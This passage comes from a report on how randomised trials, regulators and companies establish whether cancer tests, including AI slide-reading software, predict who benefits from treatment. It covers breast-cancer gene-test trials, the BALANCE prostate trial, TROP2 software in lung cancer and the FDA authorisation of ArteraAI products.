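For an interaction, the same D events are spread over four groups instead of two. With test groups of equal size, each of the four has about D/4 events and contributes 4/D to the variance, so the total is 16/D. The quantity to detect is now the logarithm of the ratio between the two hazard ratios:

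events for an interaction = 16 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln of the ratio of hazard ratios)²

Suppose a drug has a hazard ratio of 0.6 in test-positive patients and 0.9 in test-negative patients. Its overall hazard ratio is about 0.73, and a trial needs about 330 events to show that the drug works. To show that the two hazard ratios differ, where their ratio is 0.67, a trial needs about 760 events. If 10% of patients have an event during the trial, that requires about 7,600 patients. In PASS-01, a pancreatic cancer trial, about 90% of patients had progressed or died by the time of the analysis. At that rate, 760 events would require about 850 patients.

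The formula also explains the rule that detecting an interaction takes four times as many patients as detecting a main effect of the same size. In this example the interaction is larger than the overall effect, so the factor is about 2.3. McShane gives a range of two to four.

Few tests split patients in half, and the required trial size depends heavily on the proportion who test positive. The table uses the same hazard ratios, on the assumption that events are spread between the test groups in proportion to their size. In the strategy trial, everyone in the unguided arm gets the standard drug.

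| Share of patients who test positive | Test-stratified trial, interaction | Enrichment trial | Strategy trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 760 events | 120 events | 480 events |
| 25% | 1,020 events | 120 events | 1,920 events |
| 10% | 2,120 events | 120 events | 12,000 events |

Enrichment trials need relatively few randomised patients, which helps to explain their popularity with drug companies, but they evaluate the drug and not the test. When positive results are rare, investigators must also test many more people than they randomise.

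Researchers also need to forecast survival in each of the four groups to work out how many patients will produce the required number of events. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Strategies for power calculations in predictive biomarker studies in survival data*, compared three hypothetical trials of 300 patients with the same ratio of hazard ratios, 4/9. The chance of detecting the interaction was 71% in one trial but 61% in another, because patients in the latter lived longer and so had fewer events during the study.

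Even a trial of 7,600 patients may not show whether test-negative patients could skip the drug. Suppose 11.5% of patients in both test groups have an event on standard treatment. The drug would then lower the risk by about 4.4 percentage points in positive patients and 1.1 points in negative patients, and the confidence interval for negative patients would run from roughly 1 point of harm to 3 points of benefit. The trial would probably show that the drug works better in positive patients, but as Sargent and colleagues note, a trial sized for the interaction is not guaranteed to have adequate power within each group.

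### What an AI test adds to the protocol

The test must stay fixed during a trial, and an AI test has more parts that can change than a simple laboratory measurement does. Before the first patient's result counts, the developers have to lock the model, its cut-off and the steps around them, such as the software that finds tissue on the slide and the rule for combining several slides from one patient. Hu and colleagues, writing about digital measurements of blood flow in the brain, ask researchers to also specify the target population, when the measurement takes place, the quality checks and how much missing data is acceptable. A protocol for a slide test should therefore state what happens when a biopsy contains too little tumour. If the researchers drop such patients, the trial may no longer represent the people who will be offered the test.

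Slide models are sensitive to the scanner used, so the protocol should also name the permitted scanners, magnification and staining methods, and the researchers should scan some slides on two machines to see how often the label changes. If scanner differences gave the wrong label to 10% of the patients in each group, the gap between the two groups' log hazard ratios would shrink by a fifth, and the trial would need about 1,190 events instead of 760.

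Sending every slide to one central laboratory would remove much of this error, but the result would then apply only to that laboratory. A company that wanted to sell the software to hospitals with their own scanners would still have to show that those hospitals get the same labels.

Software updates are a harder problem, because an AI model will almost certainly be updated during a trial that takes eight years. Hu and colleagues count validation across algorithm versions as part of showing that a marker generalises. In an enrichment or strategy trial, the label determines what happens to the patient, so switching versions partway through would effectively give patients in the same trial different tests. The developers would have to keep the old version running until the end.

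A test-stratified trial allows more flexibility about when to run the model, because the label doesn't affect anyone's treatment. Simon points out that the treatment comparison within each test group is valid even if randomisation isn't balanced by test result. Researchers can therefore collect a slide from everyone at enrolment, store the scans and run the model just before the analysis. The developers could then use the latest version, as long as they locked it before anyone saw the outcomes by treatment. Researchers could also test a later model, or a competitor's, on the same scans in an archived-slide analysis. But if the investigators run the model late, they can't stop enrolling test-negative patients early, because they don't know who those patients are.

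The developers must also keep the trial's patients out of the training data. Even patients who enrol after the model is locked can end up there if the company updates the model on new slides from hospitals taking part in the trial. It is safest to exclude all slides from trial patients, including unlabelled ones that would be used to train a foundation model, until the analysis is finished.

Finally, the analysis plan should commit the researchers to one main claim, specifying the two treatments, the outcome, the interaction test and whether the interaction is measured on the relative or the absolute scale. It should also state how large a benefit would change treatment. If doctors and patients agree beforehand that they would use a drug only for a gain of at least 3 percentage points, readers can check whether the confidence interval for the benefit in each test group lies entirely above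 or below that threshold. Without a threshold, a company could present any statistically significant interaction as a reason to use the test.

### Cost and delay

The most common objection to such trials is that they are too big and too slow. McShane acknowledges that they can be costly and are run less often than trials that compare only treatments. In an example from Polley and colleagues, a marker is positive in 10% of patients and a trial enrols 30 patients a month. Finding 150 positive patients would mean enrolling 1,500 patients over 50 months, plus 18 months of follow-up. A presentation on the website of EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, adds that when the treatment's effect is already known, it is often unclear what hypothesis a trial of a test's usefulness is testing.

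Researchers can cut some of the cost without weakening the comparison. Sargent and colleagues suggest adding a second group of patients to an ordinary drug trial and recording little more than their test results and whether they are alive. Researchers would collect full data on doses and side effects only from the first group. This arrangement suits an AI test that needs only a routine slide.

The choice of treatments affects trial size even more. In the colon cancer example, the marker predicted the effect of only one of the two combinations. When Sargent and colleagues considered a hypothetical alternative that works best in the patients for whom fluorouracil works worst, the number of deaths needed to detect the interaction fell from 1,220 to 132. A test that chooses between treatments with opposite strengths therefore needs a far smaller trial than one that only separates patients who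 benefit more from those who benefit less.

Pooling finished trials is often the cheapest option. Five trials with 150 events each would supply about 750, roughly the number needed to detect the interaction in the worked example. McShane requires that the patients, treatments and assays be comparable, and that researchers include all relevant studies, whether or not they were published or had significant results. AI slide tests have an advantage because one locked model can score the slides from every trial, whereas different laboratories may have measured a protein with different antibodies. But the trials must still have randomised patients to the same treatments, so pooling can't replace new trials for recent drugs.

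Adaptive designs, in which researchers change parts of a trial according to rules fixed in advance, address more specific problems. Simon describes several:

- **Stopping early in one group.** If interim results suggest that negative patients aren't benefiting, the investigators stop enrolling them and carry on with positive ones. This spares patients a useless drug, but it also leaves fewer events in the negative group and so a less precise estimate of the interaction.
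- **Finding the cut-off within the trial.** The researchers try every cut-off and keep the one with the largest treatment effect. They then shuffle the treatment labels at random a thousand times or more, repeating the whole search each time, to see how often chance alone would produce an effect that large.
- **Training the model within the trial.** The researchers develop a classifier on some of the patients and test the treatment's effect only in the others whom it picks out.

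The shuffling method would correct for the kind of cut-off search that weakened the abiraterone analysis in STAMPEDE, but it does not establish an interaction. It compares the trial's result with what would happen if the drug helped nobody, so a drug that helped everyone equally would also pass. The within-trial classifier has a similar limit unless the researchers also estimate the drug's effect in the patients it rejects.

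Hot and colleagues recommend more research on recalculating the sample size partway through a trial, because the original calculation usually relies on guesses about how common each test result is and how patients in each group will fare. None of these methods reduces the number of events needed to detect a given interaction. They mainly help researchers avoid false positives or a trial that is far too large or too small.

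### Randomising patients against their test result

A test-stratified trial gives some patients a treatment that their test result suggests won't help them, and denies others a treatment that it suggests they need. This looks unethical to many doctors. When there is a strong biological reason to think that test-negative patients can't benefit, Simon shares the concern and recommends an enrichment trial. According to *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research*, a stratified trial isn't feasible when it's widely believed that the best treatment is already known for patients with some test results.

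Before a randomised trial of a treatment-selection test, nobody knows whether the test result is a good guide to treatment. The lung cancer marker ERCC1 looked convincing in one randomised trial but not in two others. If doctors had acted on the first trial, they might have withheld chemotherapy from patients it would have helped.

The strength of the objection also depends on which treatment is standard. If most patients already have chemotherapy, a negative patient randomised to it gets what she would have got without the trial. The new risk falls on patients randomised to go without it, whose test results suggest they don't need it. If the drug is new and toxic, the extra risk falls on negative patients who receive it, and investigators can limit that risk by setting a strict rule for stopping early in the negative group. Where earlier evidence suggests that the drug would harm negative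 patients, Antoniou and colleagues describe a compromise in which only positive patients are randomised and negative patients stay in the trial on standard treatment. Researchers then learn how negative patients fare on standard treatment, but not whether the drug would have changed their outcomes.

Patients must consent to the trial, so investigators have to tell them what the test result is thought to mean and how weak the evidence is. Consent is much harder to get once the test is on sale. A woman who has already paid for a report that labels her unlikely to benefit from chemotherapy has little reason to accept random assignment, and her oncologist has little reason to recommend it. The best time for a randomised trial is therefore after the developers have locked the test and before they start selling it, but that is also when they have the least evidence to offer investors and the least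 income to pay for a trial.

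## Prospective randomised trials of tests: what they found

Trials built around a test are slow and expensive, but investigators have completed several. Tests that measure gene activity in breast tumours have the longest record. Almost all the women in these trials had early cancers with hormone receptors and without high levels of HER2, the type CTX is meant for. They took endocrine therapy after surgery, and the investigators wanted to know who could safely skip chemotherapy.

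### What the 21-gene score measures

Oncotype DX measures the activity of 21 genes in a piece of the tumour. Sixteen are related to cancer, and five are reference genes that correct for the amount and quality of the sample. The laboratory averages some of the cancer genes into groups and combines everything into one sum:

unscaled score = 0.47 × HER2 group − 0.34 × oestrogen group + 1.04 × proliferation group + 0.10 × invasion group + 0.05 × CD68 − 0.08 × GSTM1 − 0.07 × BAG1

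The last three terms are single genes. The laboratory subtracts 6.7 from the total, multiplies by 20 and limits the result to between 0 and 100. One unit of gene activity is roughly a doubling, so a tumour scores about 21 points higher if its proliferation genes are twice as active, and about 7 points lower if its oestrogen genes are twice as active.

The developers chose these weights by relating gene activity to recurrence in three earlier groups of patients. They weren't looking for a difference between patients with and without chemotherapy, so they built a prognostic test. The usual answer to whether it is also predictive relies heavily on one old trial.

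### Where the belief in a high-score benefit comes from

Between 1988 and 1993, the NSABP B-20 trial randomised women with no cancer in their lymph nodes to the endocrine drug tamoxifen, with or without chemotherapy. Paik, Tang and colleagues (2006), in *Gene expression and benefit of chemotherapy in women*, ran the 21-gene test on stored tumours from 651 of the trial's roughly 2,300 patients. Chemotherapy seemed to greatly benefit women with high scores but not those with low scores.

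The developers had also used the women in the tamoxifen-only arm to build the score, but not the women who had chemotherapy. When developers fit weights to a group of patients, the weights partly capture chance patterns in that group, so the score separates good from bad outcomes better there than it would in new patients. The fitting would therefore make outcomes on tamoxifen alone look too poor in high-score women and too good in low-score women. Comparing them with the chemotherapy arm would then exaggerate the benefit of chemotherapy at high scores and hide it at low ones.

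The developers had also checked the score in 668 women on tamoxifen alone from another trial, NSABP B-14, whom they had not used to build it. The results in this group show the size of the problem. The table gives the percentage of women with a distant recurrence within ten years.

| Score | B-14, tamoxifen alone | B-20, tamoxifen alone | B-20, with chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (under 18) | 6.8% | 3.2% | 4.4% |
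| High (31 or more) | 30.5% | 39.5% | 11.9% |

The B-20 women on tamoxifen alone differ from the B-14 women in the way that overfitting would produce. If the B-14 women are used as the comparison group instead, the hazard ratio for chemotherapy is about 0.35 at high scores and 0.64 at low scores, compared with 0.26 and 1.31 in the published analysis. There may still be an interaction between score and chemotherapy, but it is much weaker. This comparison is also not randomised, because the B-14 women came from a different trial, and chance could explain some of the difference between the two tamoxifen groups.

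B-20's second weakness is that it enrolled women before hospitals routinely tested for HER2, and HER2 activity raises the score. Geyer, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *21-Gene assay as predictor of chemotherapy benefit in HER2-negative breast cancer*, estimated that 67 of the 164 high-score women had HER2-positive tumours, for which the test is not used today. After excluding women with HER2-positive tumours, they still found a large benefit from chemotherapy. With the cut-offs that later trials adopted, chemotherapy's hazard ratio for distant recurrence was 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.62) at scores above 25, 0.61 (0.26 to 1.35) at 11 to 25, and 1.19 (0.41 to 3.51) at 10 or below. The interaction p-value was 0.014. The absolute benefit above 25 was 25.5 percentage points, with an interval from 7.8 to 43.2. This analysis addresses HER2 but not the overlap between the training patients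 and the test patients.

The one independent check is an analysis of archived samples from SWOG-8814, a trial in postmenopausal women with cancer in their lymph nodes. *Gene expression profiling tests to guide adjuvant chemotherapy decisions*, a systematic review by Cooper, Nalbant and colleagues (2025), reports its hazard ratios for relapse or death over ten years: 1.02 (0.54 to 1.93) at low scores, 0.72 (0.39 to 1.31) at intermediate scores and 0.59 (0.35 to 1.01) at high scores. The order is the same as in B-20, but the differences are smaller. A rough comparison of the high and low groups gives a p-value of about 0.2, though an analysis that used the whole range of scores would have more power. Cooper and colleagues call the evidence that the test predicts chemotherapy benefit in such women "equivocal", which seems fair.

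### Four trials of leaving out chemotherapy

Investigators have since run four large randomised trials of three gene tests in early breast cancer. The tests were the 21-gene score, the 70-gene MammaPrint and the 50-gene Prosigna.

| Trial | Test | Patients randomised | Limit set beforehand | Outcome without chemotherapy | Outcome with chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAILORx | 21 genes | 6,711 with no positive nodes and a score of 11–25 | Five-year rate falling from 90% to 87% | 83.3% free of invasive disease at 9 years | 84.3% |
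| RxPONDER | 21 genes | 5,083 with 1–3 positive nodes and a score of 0–25 | None; it asked whether chemotherapy helped | 91.0% free of invasive disease at 5 years | 92.2% |
| MINDACT | 70 genes | Women whose gene result and clinical risk disagreed | Five-year rate above 92% without chemotherapy | 94.7% free of distant metastasis at 5 years | Not part of the main test |
| OPTIMA | 50 genes | 4,429 with up to nine positive nodes, any score | Loss of 3 points overall, 3.5 points at low scores | 93.6% free of invasive breast cancer at 5 years (low scores) | 94.8% (low scores) |

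### TAILORx

The TAILORx investigators assumed from the B-20 result that women with high scores needed chemotherapy and women with very low scores did not, so they randomised only those in between. They lowered the cut-offs from 18 and 31 to 11 and 25 to reduce the chance of undertreatment. Sparano, Gray and colleagues (2018), in *Adjuvant Chemotherapy Guided by a 21-Gene Expression Assay in Breast Cancer*, report that 1,619 women with scores of 10 or less had endocrine therapy alone, and that the investigators assigned chemotherapy to all 1,389 women with scores of 26 or more.

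In the randomised group, women on endocrine therapy alone had 1.08 times the rate of recurrence, second cancer or death of women who also had chemotherapy (confidence interval 0.94 to 1.24). The whole interval is below 1.322, the ratio the investigators had decided in advance would be unacceptable. Overall survival at nine years was 93.9% without chemotherapy and 93.8% with it.

Two features of the trial made the results of the two arms more similar. Of the women assigned to chemotherapy, 18.4% didn't take it, and 5.4% of those assigned to go without had it anyway, so the measured difference would be about three-quarters of any real effect. The investigators had expected some of this and increased the randomised group by 73% to compensate. The main outcome also included many events that chemotherapy does little to prevent, and only 199 of the 836 first events were distant recurrences. For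 distant recurrence the ratio was 1.10, with a confidence interval of very roughly 0.83 to 1.45. At the upper end, about 2 more women in 100 would have a distant recurrence within nine years without chemotherapy. Most women would probably accept that risk to avoid the treatment.

Among women with scores of 11 to 25, distant recurrence became more common as the score rose, but the relative effect of chemotherapy did not change significantly. So the score behaved as a prognostic test in these women, the only ones in whom TAILORx can test whether it predicts the effect of chemotherapy.

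Age was a better guide to who benefited from chemotherapy. Among women aged 50 or younger, chemotherapy lowered distant recurrence at nine years by 1.6 percentage points at scores of 16 to 20, and by 6.5 points at scores of 21 to 25. These analyses were exploratory, and the interaction with age was significant for invasive disease (p = 0.03) but not for distant recurrence (p = 0.12). Only 13% of the premenopausal women received drugs to suppress their ovaries, so some of the benefit may have come from chemotherapy's effect on the ovaries.

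### The missing arm in TAILORx

TAILORx supports leaving out chemotherapy at scores up to 25, but it does not show that women with higher scores need it. The trial had no comparison group for them. At five years, 93.0% of the high-score women were free of distant recurrence, which is consistent with chemotherapy preventing many recurrences or almost none.

The investigators estimated how the high-score women in TAILORx would have done on endocrine therapy alone, using the effect of chemotherapy from the earlier trial. CancerNetwork's *High Recurrence Score Linked with Chemotherapy Success in Breast Cancer* gives the expected rates, and The ASCO Post's *Secondary Analysis of TAILORx* gives the observed rates for the two score bands. The last column of the table is based on a different assumption, that chemotherapy had the same small relative effect on distant recurrence at high scores as it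 had in the randomised women.

| Score | Free of distant recurrence at 5 years, with chemotherapy | Expected without it, using the earlier trial's effect | Expected without it if the score were only prognostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26–30 | 94.6% | 89.6% | 94.1% |
| 31–100 | 91.9% | 70.7% | 91.1% |
| All, 26–100 | 93.0% | 78.8% | 92.3% |

The estimated benefit is 14 percentage points under the first assumption and less than 1 point under the second. The TAILORx data can't show which assumption is correct. The hazard ratio implied by 93.0% and 78.8% is about 0.30, close to the B-20 figure of 0.27, because the investigators used the B-20 effect in their estimate. Joseph Sparano, who led the trial, acknowledges in the National Cancer Institute's *Analysis Shows Women with High Breast Cancer Recurrence Scores Benefit from Chemo* that the comparison "is not a substitute for a randomized trial".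 He adds that nobody will ever run one in these women, because the benefit of chemotherapy is so clear.

The truth probably lies between the two columns. With the SWOG-8814 hazard ratio of 0.59, chemotherapy would prevent a distant recurrence within five years in about 5 of every 100 women with scores above 30, which is a good reason to offer it. The case for chemotherapy is weakest at scores of 26 to 30, which make up 43% of the high-score group. Ma, Oladeru and Singh (2020), in *Association of Adjuvant Chemotherapy With Overall Survival*, note that no prospective study has examined leaving out chemotherapy in that range.

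### RxPONDER

RxPONDER came closer to testing whether the score is predictive. According to Kalinsky, Barlow and colleagues (2021) in *21-Gene Assay to Inform Chemotherapy Benefit in Node-Positive Breast Cancer*, its primary objective was to determine whether chemotherapy helped and whether the score influenced how much. The planned test of the second question found no significant interaction between chemotherapy and the score (p = 0.35, as reported in *Clinical Utility of Multigene Profiling Assays in Early-Stage Invasive Breast Cancer*, a guideline from Ontario).

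Menopausal status did influence the benefit (p = 0.008):

| | Free of invasive disease at 5 years, endocrine therapy alone | With chemotherapy | Hazard ratio for chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premenopausal (about a third) | 89.0% | 93.9% | 0.60 (0.43 to 0.83) |
| Postmenopausal | 91.9% | 91.3% | 1.02 (0.82 to 1.26) |

Menopausal status, which any doctor can establish without a laboratory, turned out to be the predictive marker. SWOG's *RxPONDER results published NEJM* (2021), a statement from the research network that ran the trial, reports that among premenopausal women the absolute benefit of chemotherapy grew with the score but the relative benefit did not. That is the pattern of a purely prognostic test, though a doctor can still use the score to tell a premenopausal woman roughly how much she can expect to gain from chemotherapy.

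The null result is limited because the trial enrolled nobody with a score above 25, where B-20 showed its large effect, and a narrow range of scores makes an interaction harder to detect. But the B-20 hazard ratios also fell steadily across the lower scores, from 1.19 to 0.61, and neither RxPONDER nor TAILORx found this trend. Cooper and colleagues point out that patients knew their score before agreeing to randomisation, so women with scores near 25 may have been more likely to decline and choose chemotherapy.

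It's also unclear how chemotherapy helped the premenopausal women. Kevin Kalinsky, who led the trial, says in the interview *The Use of Genomic Assays to Guide Chemotherapy in Breast Cancer* (2026) that only about 16% of premenopausal women in the endocrine-therapy arm had ovarian suppression. If chemotherapy worked mainly by shutting down the ovaries, drugs that do the same might have replaced it.

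### MINDACT and OPTIMA

MINDACT enrolled 6,693 women and classified each woman's risk twice, once by clinical features such as tumour size and grade, and once by the gene test MammaPrint. According to *Advances in Breast Cancer Diagnostics*, a review, about 46% of the women at high clinical risk had a low-risk gene result. The investigators randomised women whose two results conflicted to follow one method or the other.

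The main analysis, however, covered only the 644 women with high clinical risk and low genomic risk who went without chemotherapy, so it did not compare the arms. Their five-year rate of survival without distant metastasis was 94.7%, clearly above the 92% threshold set for the test. This is a prognostic finding. The randomised comparison among women with high clinical and low genomic risk favoured chemotherapy by about 1.5 percentage points, well within the range of chance. Women at high risk by both methods all had chemotherapy, and women at low risk by both had none, so MINDACT can't show whether MammaPrint separates women who benefit from chemotherapy from those who don't. Cooper and colleagues make the same point about its design.

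OPTIMA is the newest of the four and enrolled patients with more advanced disease, including some with four to nine positive lymph nodes. In this strategy trial, everyone in the control arm had chemotherapy, while only patients with a Prosigna score above 60 had it in the test-directed arm. Patients did not know which arm they were in. CancerNetwork's *Prosigna-Guided Adjuvant Therapy Shows Noninferiority in ER+/HER2– Breast Cancer* (2026) reports that 90.3% of patients in the test-directed arm and 91.8% in the control arm were free of invasive breast cancer at five years. The 1.5-point difference met the 3-point non-inferiority margin.

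About two-thirds of patients had low scores, and only these patients were treated differently in the two arms. Their results were 93.6% without chemotherapy and 94.8% with it, and the trial ruled out a loss of more than 2 percentage points from omitting chemotherapy. In The ASCO Post's *Phase III OPTIMA Trial* (2026), chief investigator Robert Stein says this means chemotherapy prevents at most two recurrences for every 100 patients treated.

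The overall figures also imply that the other third, the patients with high scores, did about 2 to 3 points better in the control arm, although they were supposed to have the same chemotherapy in both arms. Chance is the obvious explanation, and the gap illustrates how much random variation surrounds a measured difference of 1.2 points.

The low-score result is a good basis for offering patients the choice to skip chemotherapy, but follow-up was short. The median was 4.0 years, and 63% of patients had been followed for less than five. Kalinsky notes that at least half of recurrences in this type of cancer come after the first five years, although any benefit from chemotherapy appears mostly before then.

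UNC Health's *Hormone therapy or chemotherapy* (2026), from the institution where a developer of the test works, describes OPTIMA as the highest level of evidence that Prosigna "can accurately predict chemotherapy benefit". OPTIMA can't show that, because it assigned chemotherapy to every patient with a high score. We therefore don't know whether chemotherapy helped them more than it would have helped patients with low scores, and a larger trial of the same design wouldn't tell us. The article's other claim, that the test can guide safe omission of chemotherapy, has good support.

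OPTIMA may also help to explain the premenopausal result in RxPONDER. Its premenopausal patients had to take ovarian suppression for at least three years, and among those with low scores the rate of events without chemotherapy was 1.04 times the rate with it (0.60 to 1.80), compared with 1.67 times in RxPONDER. This fits the idea that ovarian suppression can replace chemotherapy, but a difference this large between the ratios would arise by chance about 15% of the time, and OPTIMA excluded women under 40. A true ratio at the upper limit of 1.80 would still mean a loss of about 3.5 points at five years. Jame Abraham, a breast cancer specialist at the Cleveland Clinic, told The ASCO Post that all four trials showed ovarian suppression plus endocrine therapy to be no worse than chemotherapy when the gene result is favourable. Only OPTIMA required suppression, so this overstates what the other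 three showed.

### BALANCE

TAILORx, RxPONDER and OPTIMA did not randomly assign any high-score patients to go without chemotherapy. MINDACT randomised chemotherapy both in women with high-risk gene results and in women with low-risk ones, but the two groups also differed in clinical risk. BALANCE, an NRG Oncology trial, avoided both problems. It enrolled men whose prostate cancer had recurred after surgery. The investigators first sorted the tumours into a subtype called luminal B and all others, using a gene-expression test based on PAM50, the 50-gene classification that also underlies Prosigna. Within each group, they then randomised men to radiotherapy plus either a placebo or apalutamide, a drug that blocks the effect of testosterone on the tumour.

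Among the 127 men with luminal B tumours, 72% on apalutamide and 54% on placebo were free of biochemical failure (a renewed rise in PSA) after five years. The drug made no difference in the other men. If the 18-point gain is accurate, doctors would have to treat five or six men with luminal B tumours to prevent one biochemical failure.

This is the right design for testing a claim of prediction, and the results fit the pattern a predictive test should produce, but there were few failures. The two percentages correspond to a hazard ratio of about 0.53 and roughly 47 failures, just enough for significance within the luminal B group (p of about 0.04). Showing that the drug's effect differs between the groups takes more data. If the other men had about as many failures and a hazard ratio of 1, the interaction p-value would be about 0.13. Reliably detecting a difference that large would take around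 320 failures, perhaps three times as many as BALANCE had.

The endpoint is another limitation, because a rising PSA often comes years before a metastasis, and many men with a rising PSA die of something else. The result is a better reason to run a larger trial with metastasis as the outcome than to withhold apalutamide from men with other subtypes.

### Trials under way and trials that depend on an AI test

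Several ongoing trials use gene tests to decide who takes part. Kalinsky mentions RxFINE-Low, which will study the 21-gene score in women with more extensive disease, including those with four or more positive nodes. He also mentions SWOG S2206, an enrichment trial that randomises only women in MammaPrint's highest-risk category to chemotherapy before surgery, with or without the immunotherapy drug durvalumab. S2206 will show whether durvalumab helps these women, but not whether MammaPrint is needed to identify who benefits.

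The AI test furthest advanced in drug trials is for lung cancer. Datopotamab deruxtecan is an antibody that attaches to TROP2, a protein on tumour cells, and carries a chemotherapy drug into them. Pathologists' visual grading of TROP2 had not identified the patients who benefited. AstraZeneca, which develops the drug with Daiichi Sankyo, therefore trained software to measure the TROP2 stain in each tumour cell and calculate the share on the membrane rather than inside the cell. A tumour counts as positive if at least 75% of its cells have a membrane share of 0.56 or less. The reasoning is that cells with TROP2 in their interior are drawing the protein in and would draw in the drug with it.

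In 2024 Marina Garassino and colleagues applied the software to stored samples from TROPION-Lung01, which compared the drug with docetaxel. The hazard ratio for progression or death was 0.57 in positive patients and 1.16 in negative patients, with an interaction p-value of about 0.006. The analysis was exploratory, and only a little over half of the trial's patients had usable samples, so by the standards for archived samples it needed confirmation.

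TROPION-Lung10, a phase 3 trial, assesses its primary outcomes, progression-free and overall survival, in patients whom the software classes as positive. It enrols people with untreated non-squamous lung cancer and high levels of PD-L1, a protein that doctors use to select patients for immunotherapy. They receive one of three treatments: datopotamab deruxtecan with the immunotherapy drug rilvegostomig, rilvegostomig alone, or pembrolizumab, the standard immunotherapy.

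A success there would show that the combination beats pembrolizumab in TROP2-positive patients, but not that the software picks the right patients, since the combination might beat pembrolizumab in TROP2-negative patients too. The benefit might also come from rilvegostomig, which doesn't target TROP2. To test the software, the investigators would have to compare the combination with rilvegostomig alone, in both positive and negative patients, and report the interaction.

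The randomised evidence for AI slide tests in breast and prostate cancer comes mainly from archived slides so far, and the gene-test trials are a natural source of more. TAILORx is the strongest candidate, as the CTX developers recognised. It had 836 events, so an AI test that split its randomised women in half would have an 80% chance of showing an interaction if the chemotherapy hazard ratio in one half were 0.68 times that in the other. For distant recurrence alone, with 199 events, the ratio would have to be about 0.45. OPTIMA has about 2,800 low-score patients who were randomly assigned to chemotherapy or none, but only about 140 events have occurred among them so far. Neither trial randomly assigned patients with high gene scores to go without chemotherapy, so an AI study using either one would lack that comparison too.

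## What regulators, guideline bodies and companies say the tests can do

Few doctors have time to read the trials behind a test, so most learn what it can do from regulators, guidelines and the company that sells it. These sources can differ considerably, as they do for two Artera products with similar names. ArteraAI Prostate is software that the FDA has authorised to forecast risk. The ArteraAI Prostate Test is a laboratory service that Artera also sells to predict who benefits from hormone therapy, and the FDA has not cleared or approved it.

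### What the FDA authorised

The FDA (2025) authorised ArteraAI Prostate on 31 July 2025 through its De Novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent on the market. The software estimates a man's risk of distant metastasis and of death from prostate cancer within ten years. It is for men aged 55 or older whose cancer has not spread and who could have surgery, radiotherapy or active surveillance (regular checks, with treatment only if the cancer progresses). The FDA says the software is meant to be used alongside other clinical information to help doctors make "prognostic risk-based decisions".

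The authorisation does not cover claims about who benefits from a treatment. The FDA requires a new submission for any major change in a device's intended use, so Artera would need one to add a hormone therapy claim to this product.

In its decision summary, the FDA relies on a study of 886 men at three US sites, diagnosed since 2005. Innolitics, a firm that republishes FDA device summaries, has the full results:

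| Software's result | Men | Metastasis within 10 years | Death from prostate cancer within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 144 | 28.1% | 10.2% |
| Intermediate risk | 214 | 6.6% | 1.1% |
| Low risk | 528 | 3.3% | 0.6% |

This is good evidence that the test is prognostic, although only 13 men died of prostate cancer, so the forecasts of death are much less certain than those of metastasis. The forecasts may also be too low for some men. Among men in the low-risk category, the estimated risk of metastasis was 9.0% for African American men and 2.9% for other men, but the 9.0% estimate is based on only 36 men and two metastases.

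The study could not have shown who benefits from hormone therapy, because it grouped all the men who had radiotherapy together, whether or not they also had hormone therapy. High-risk men had a ten-year metastasis risk of 33.4% after radiotherapy, 22.6% after surgery and 23.1% on active surveillance. Doctors and patients chose these treatments, so the figures don't show that radiotherapy is worse than surveillance. The FDA used them only to check that the software separated high-risk from low-risk men within each treatment group.

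The FDA (2026) cleared a second Artera product, ArteraAI Breast, on 4 May 2026. It used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case ArteraAI Prostate. The authorised use is again prognostic: the software forecasts distant metastasis after surgery for early breast cancer with hormone receptors and without high HER2. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* breaks down the ten-year risk of metastasis by treatment:

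| Software's result | Endocrine therapy only | Any chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 12.4% (7.8% to 19.4%) | 17.0% (11.9% to 24.0%) |
| Low risk | 2.8% (1.5% to 5.4%) | 3.3% (1.1% to 9.9%) |

High-risk patients who had chemotherapy did slightly worse than those who did not. The gap could be due to chance, or to doctors giving chemotherapy to the patients whose tumours looked most dangerous. The table therefore does not show whether chemotherapy harms or helps high-risk patients.

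The "high risk" label doesn't mark where chemotherapy becomes worthwhile either. Artera chose the cut-off partly to make both groups large enough for later studies. Within the high-risk group, ten-year risk ranged from 13.1% for the lower scores to 27.7% for the highest. Near the cut-off, the label can depend on the laboratory. When three laboratories each scanned the same 50 samples five times on the same model of scanner, 47 samples got the same label every time. One borderline sample was low-risk on all five scans at one laboratory and high-risk on all five at another.

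### The laboratory test

The ArteraAI Prostate Test reaches doctors by a different legal route, as a laboratory-developed test, which a single laboratory designs and runs on samples that doctors send in. US law requires such a laboratory to hold a certificate under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), which cover its staff, procedures and the accuracy of its measurements. The laboratory can get this certificate without evidence that the result helps doctors choose a treatment. The FDA issued a rule in 2024 to regulate these tests as medical devices, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025.

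| | ArteraAI Prostate | ArteraAI Prostate Test |
|---|---|---|
| Legal route | FDA De Novo authorisation | Laboratory-developed test |
| Where it runs | Pathology laboratories with an approved scanner | One laboratory in Jacksonville, Florida |
| Information used | Slides | Slides and clinical data |
| Forecasts risk | Yes | Yes |
| Claims to predict hormone therapy benefit | No | Yes, for intermediate-risk men |

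The FDA's review doesn't apply even to the laboratory test's risk forecasts, because the two products use different information. The authorised software's report includes any clinical data a user enters, but its calculation doesn't use them.

On its website for doctors, Artera states that only about a third of men with intermediate-risk cancer benefit from short-term hormone therapy. That figure is the share of men who test positive. Hormone therapy prevented a metastasis in only about one in ten of them, and the trial did not rule out a small benefit for men who tested negative.

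The company also seems to have combined two versions of its trial result. The hazard ratios on the page match the 2023 paper, but the number of patients (1,719) and the interaction p-value (0.002) match the 2022 conference version. The p-value in the 2023 paper was 0.01, which is weaker evidence for an interaction.

Artera distinguishes the two products in its press release about the FDA decision, but its chief executive, Andre Esteva, says there that the decision "validates the power of our MMAI platform". MMAI stands for multimodal AI, which combines images with clinical data, whereas the FDA authorised a model that uses images alone. Urology Times (2025) ended its report on the authorisation with a quotation welcoming a test that can identify who will respond best to abiraterone. A reader could easily assume that the FDA had reviewed that claim too.

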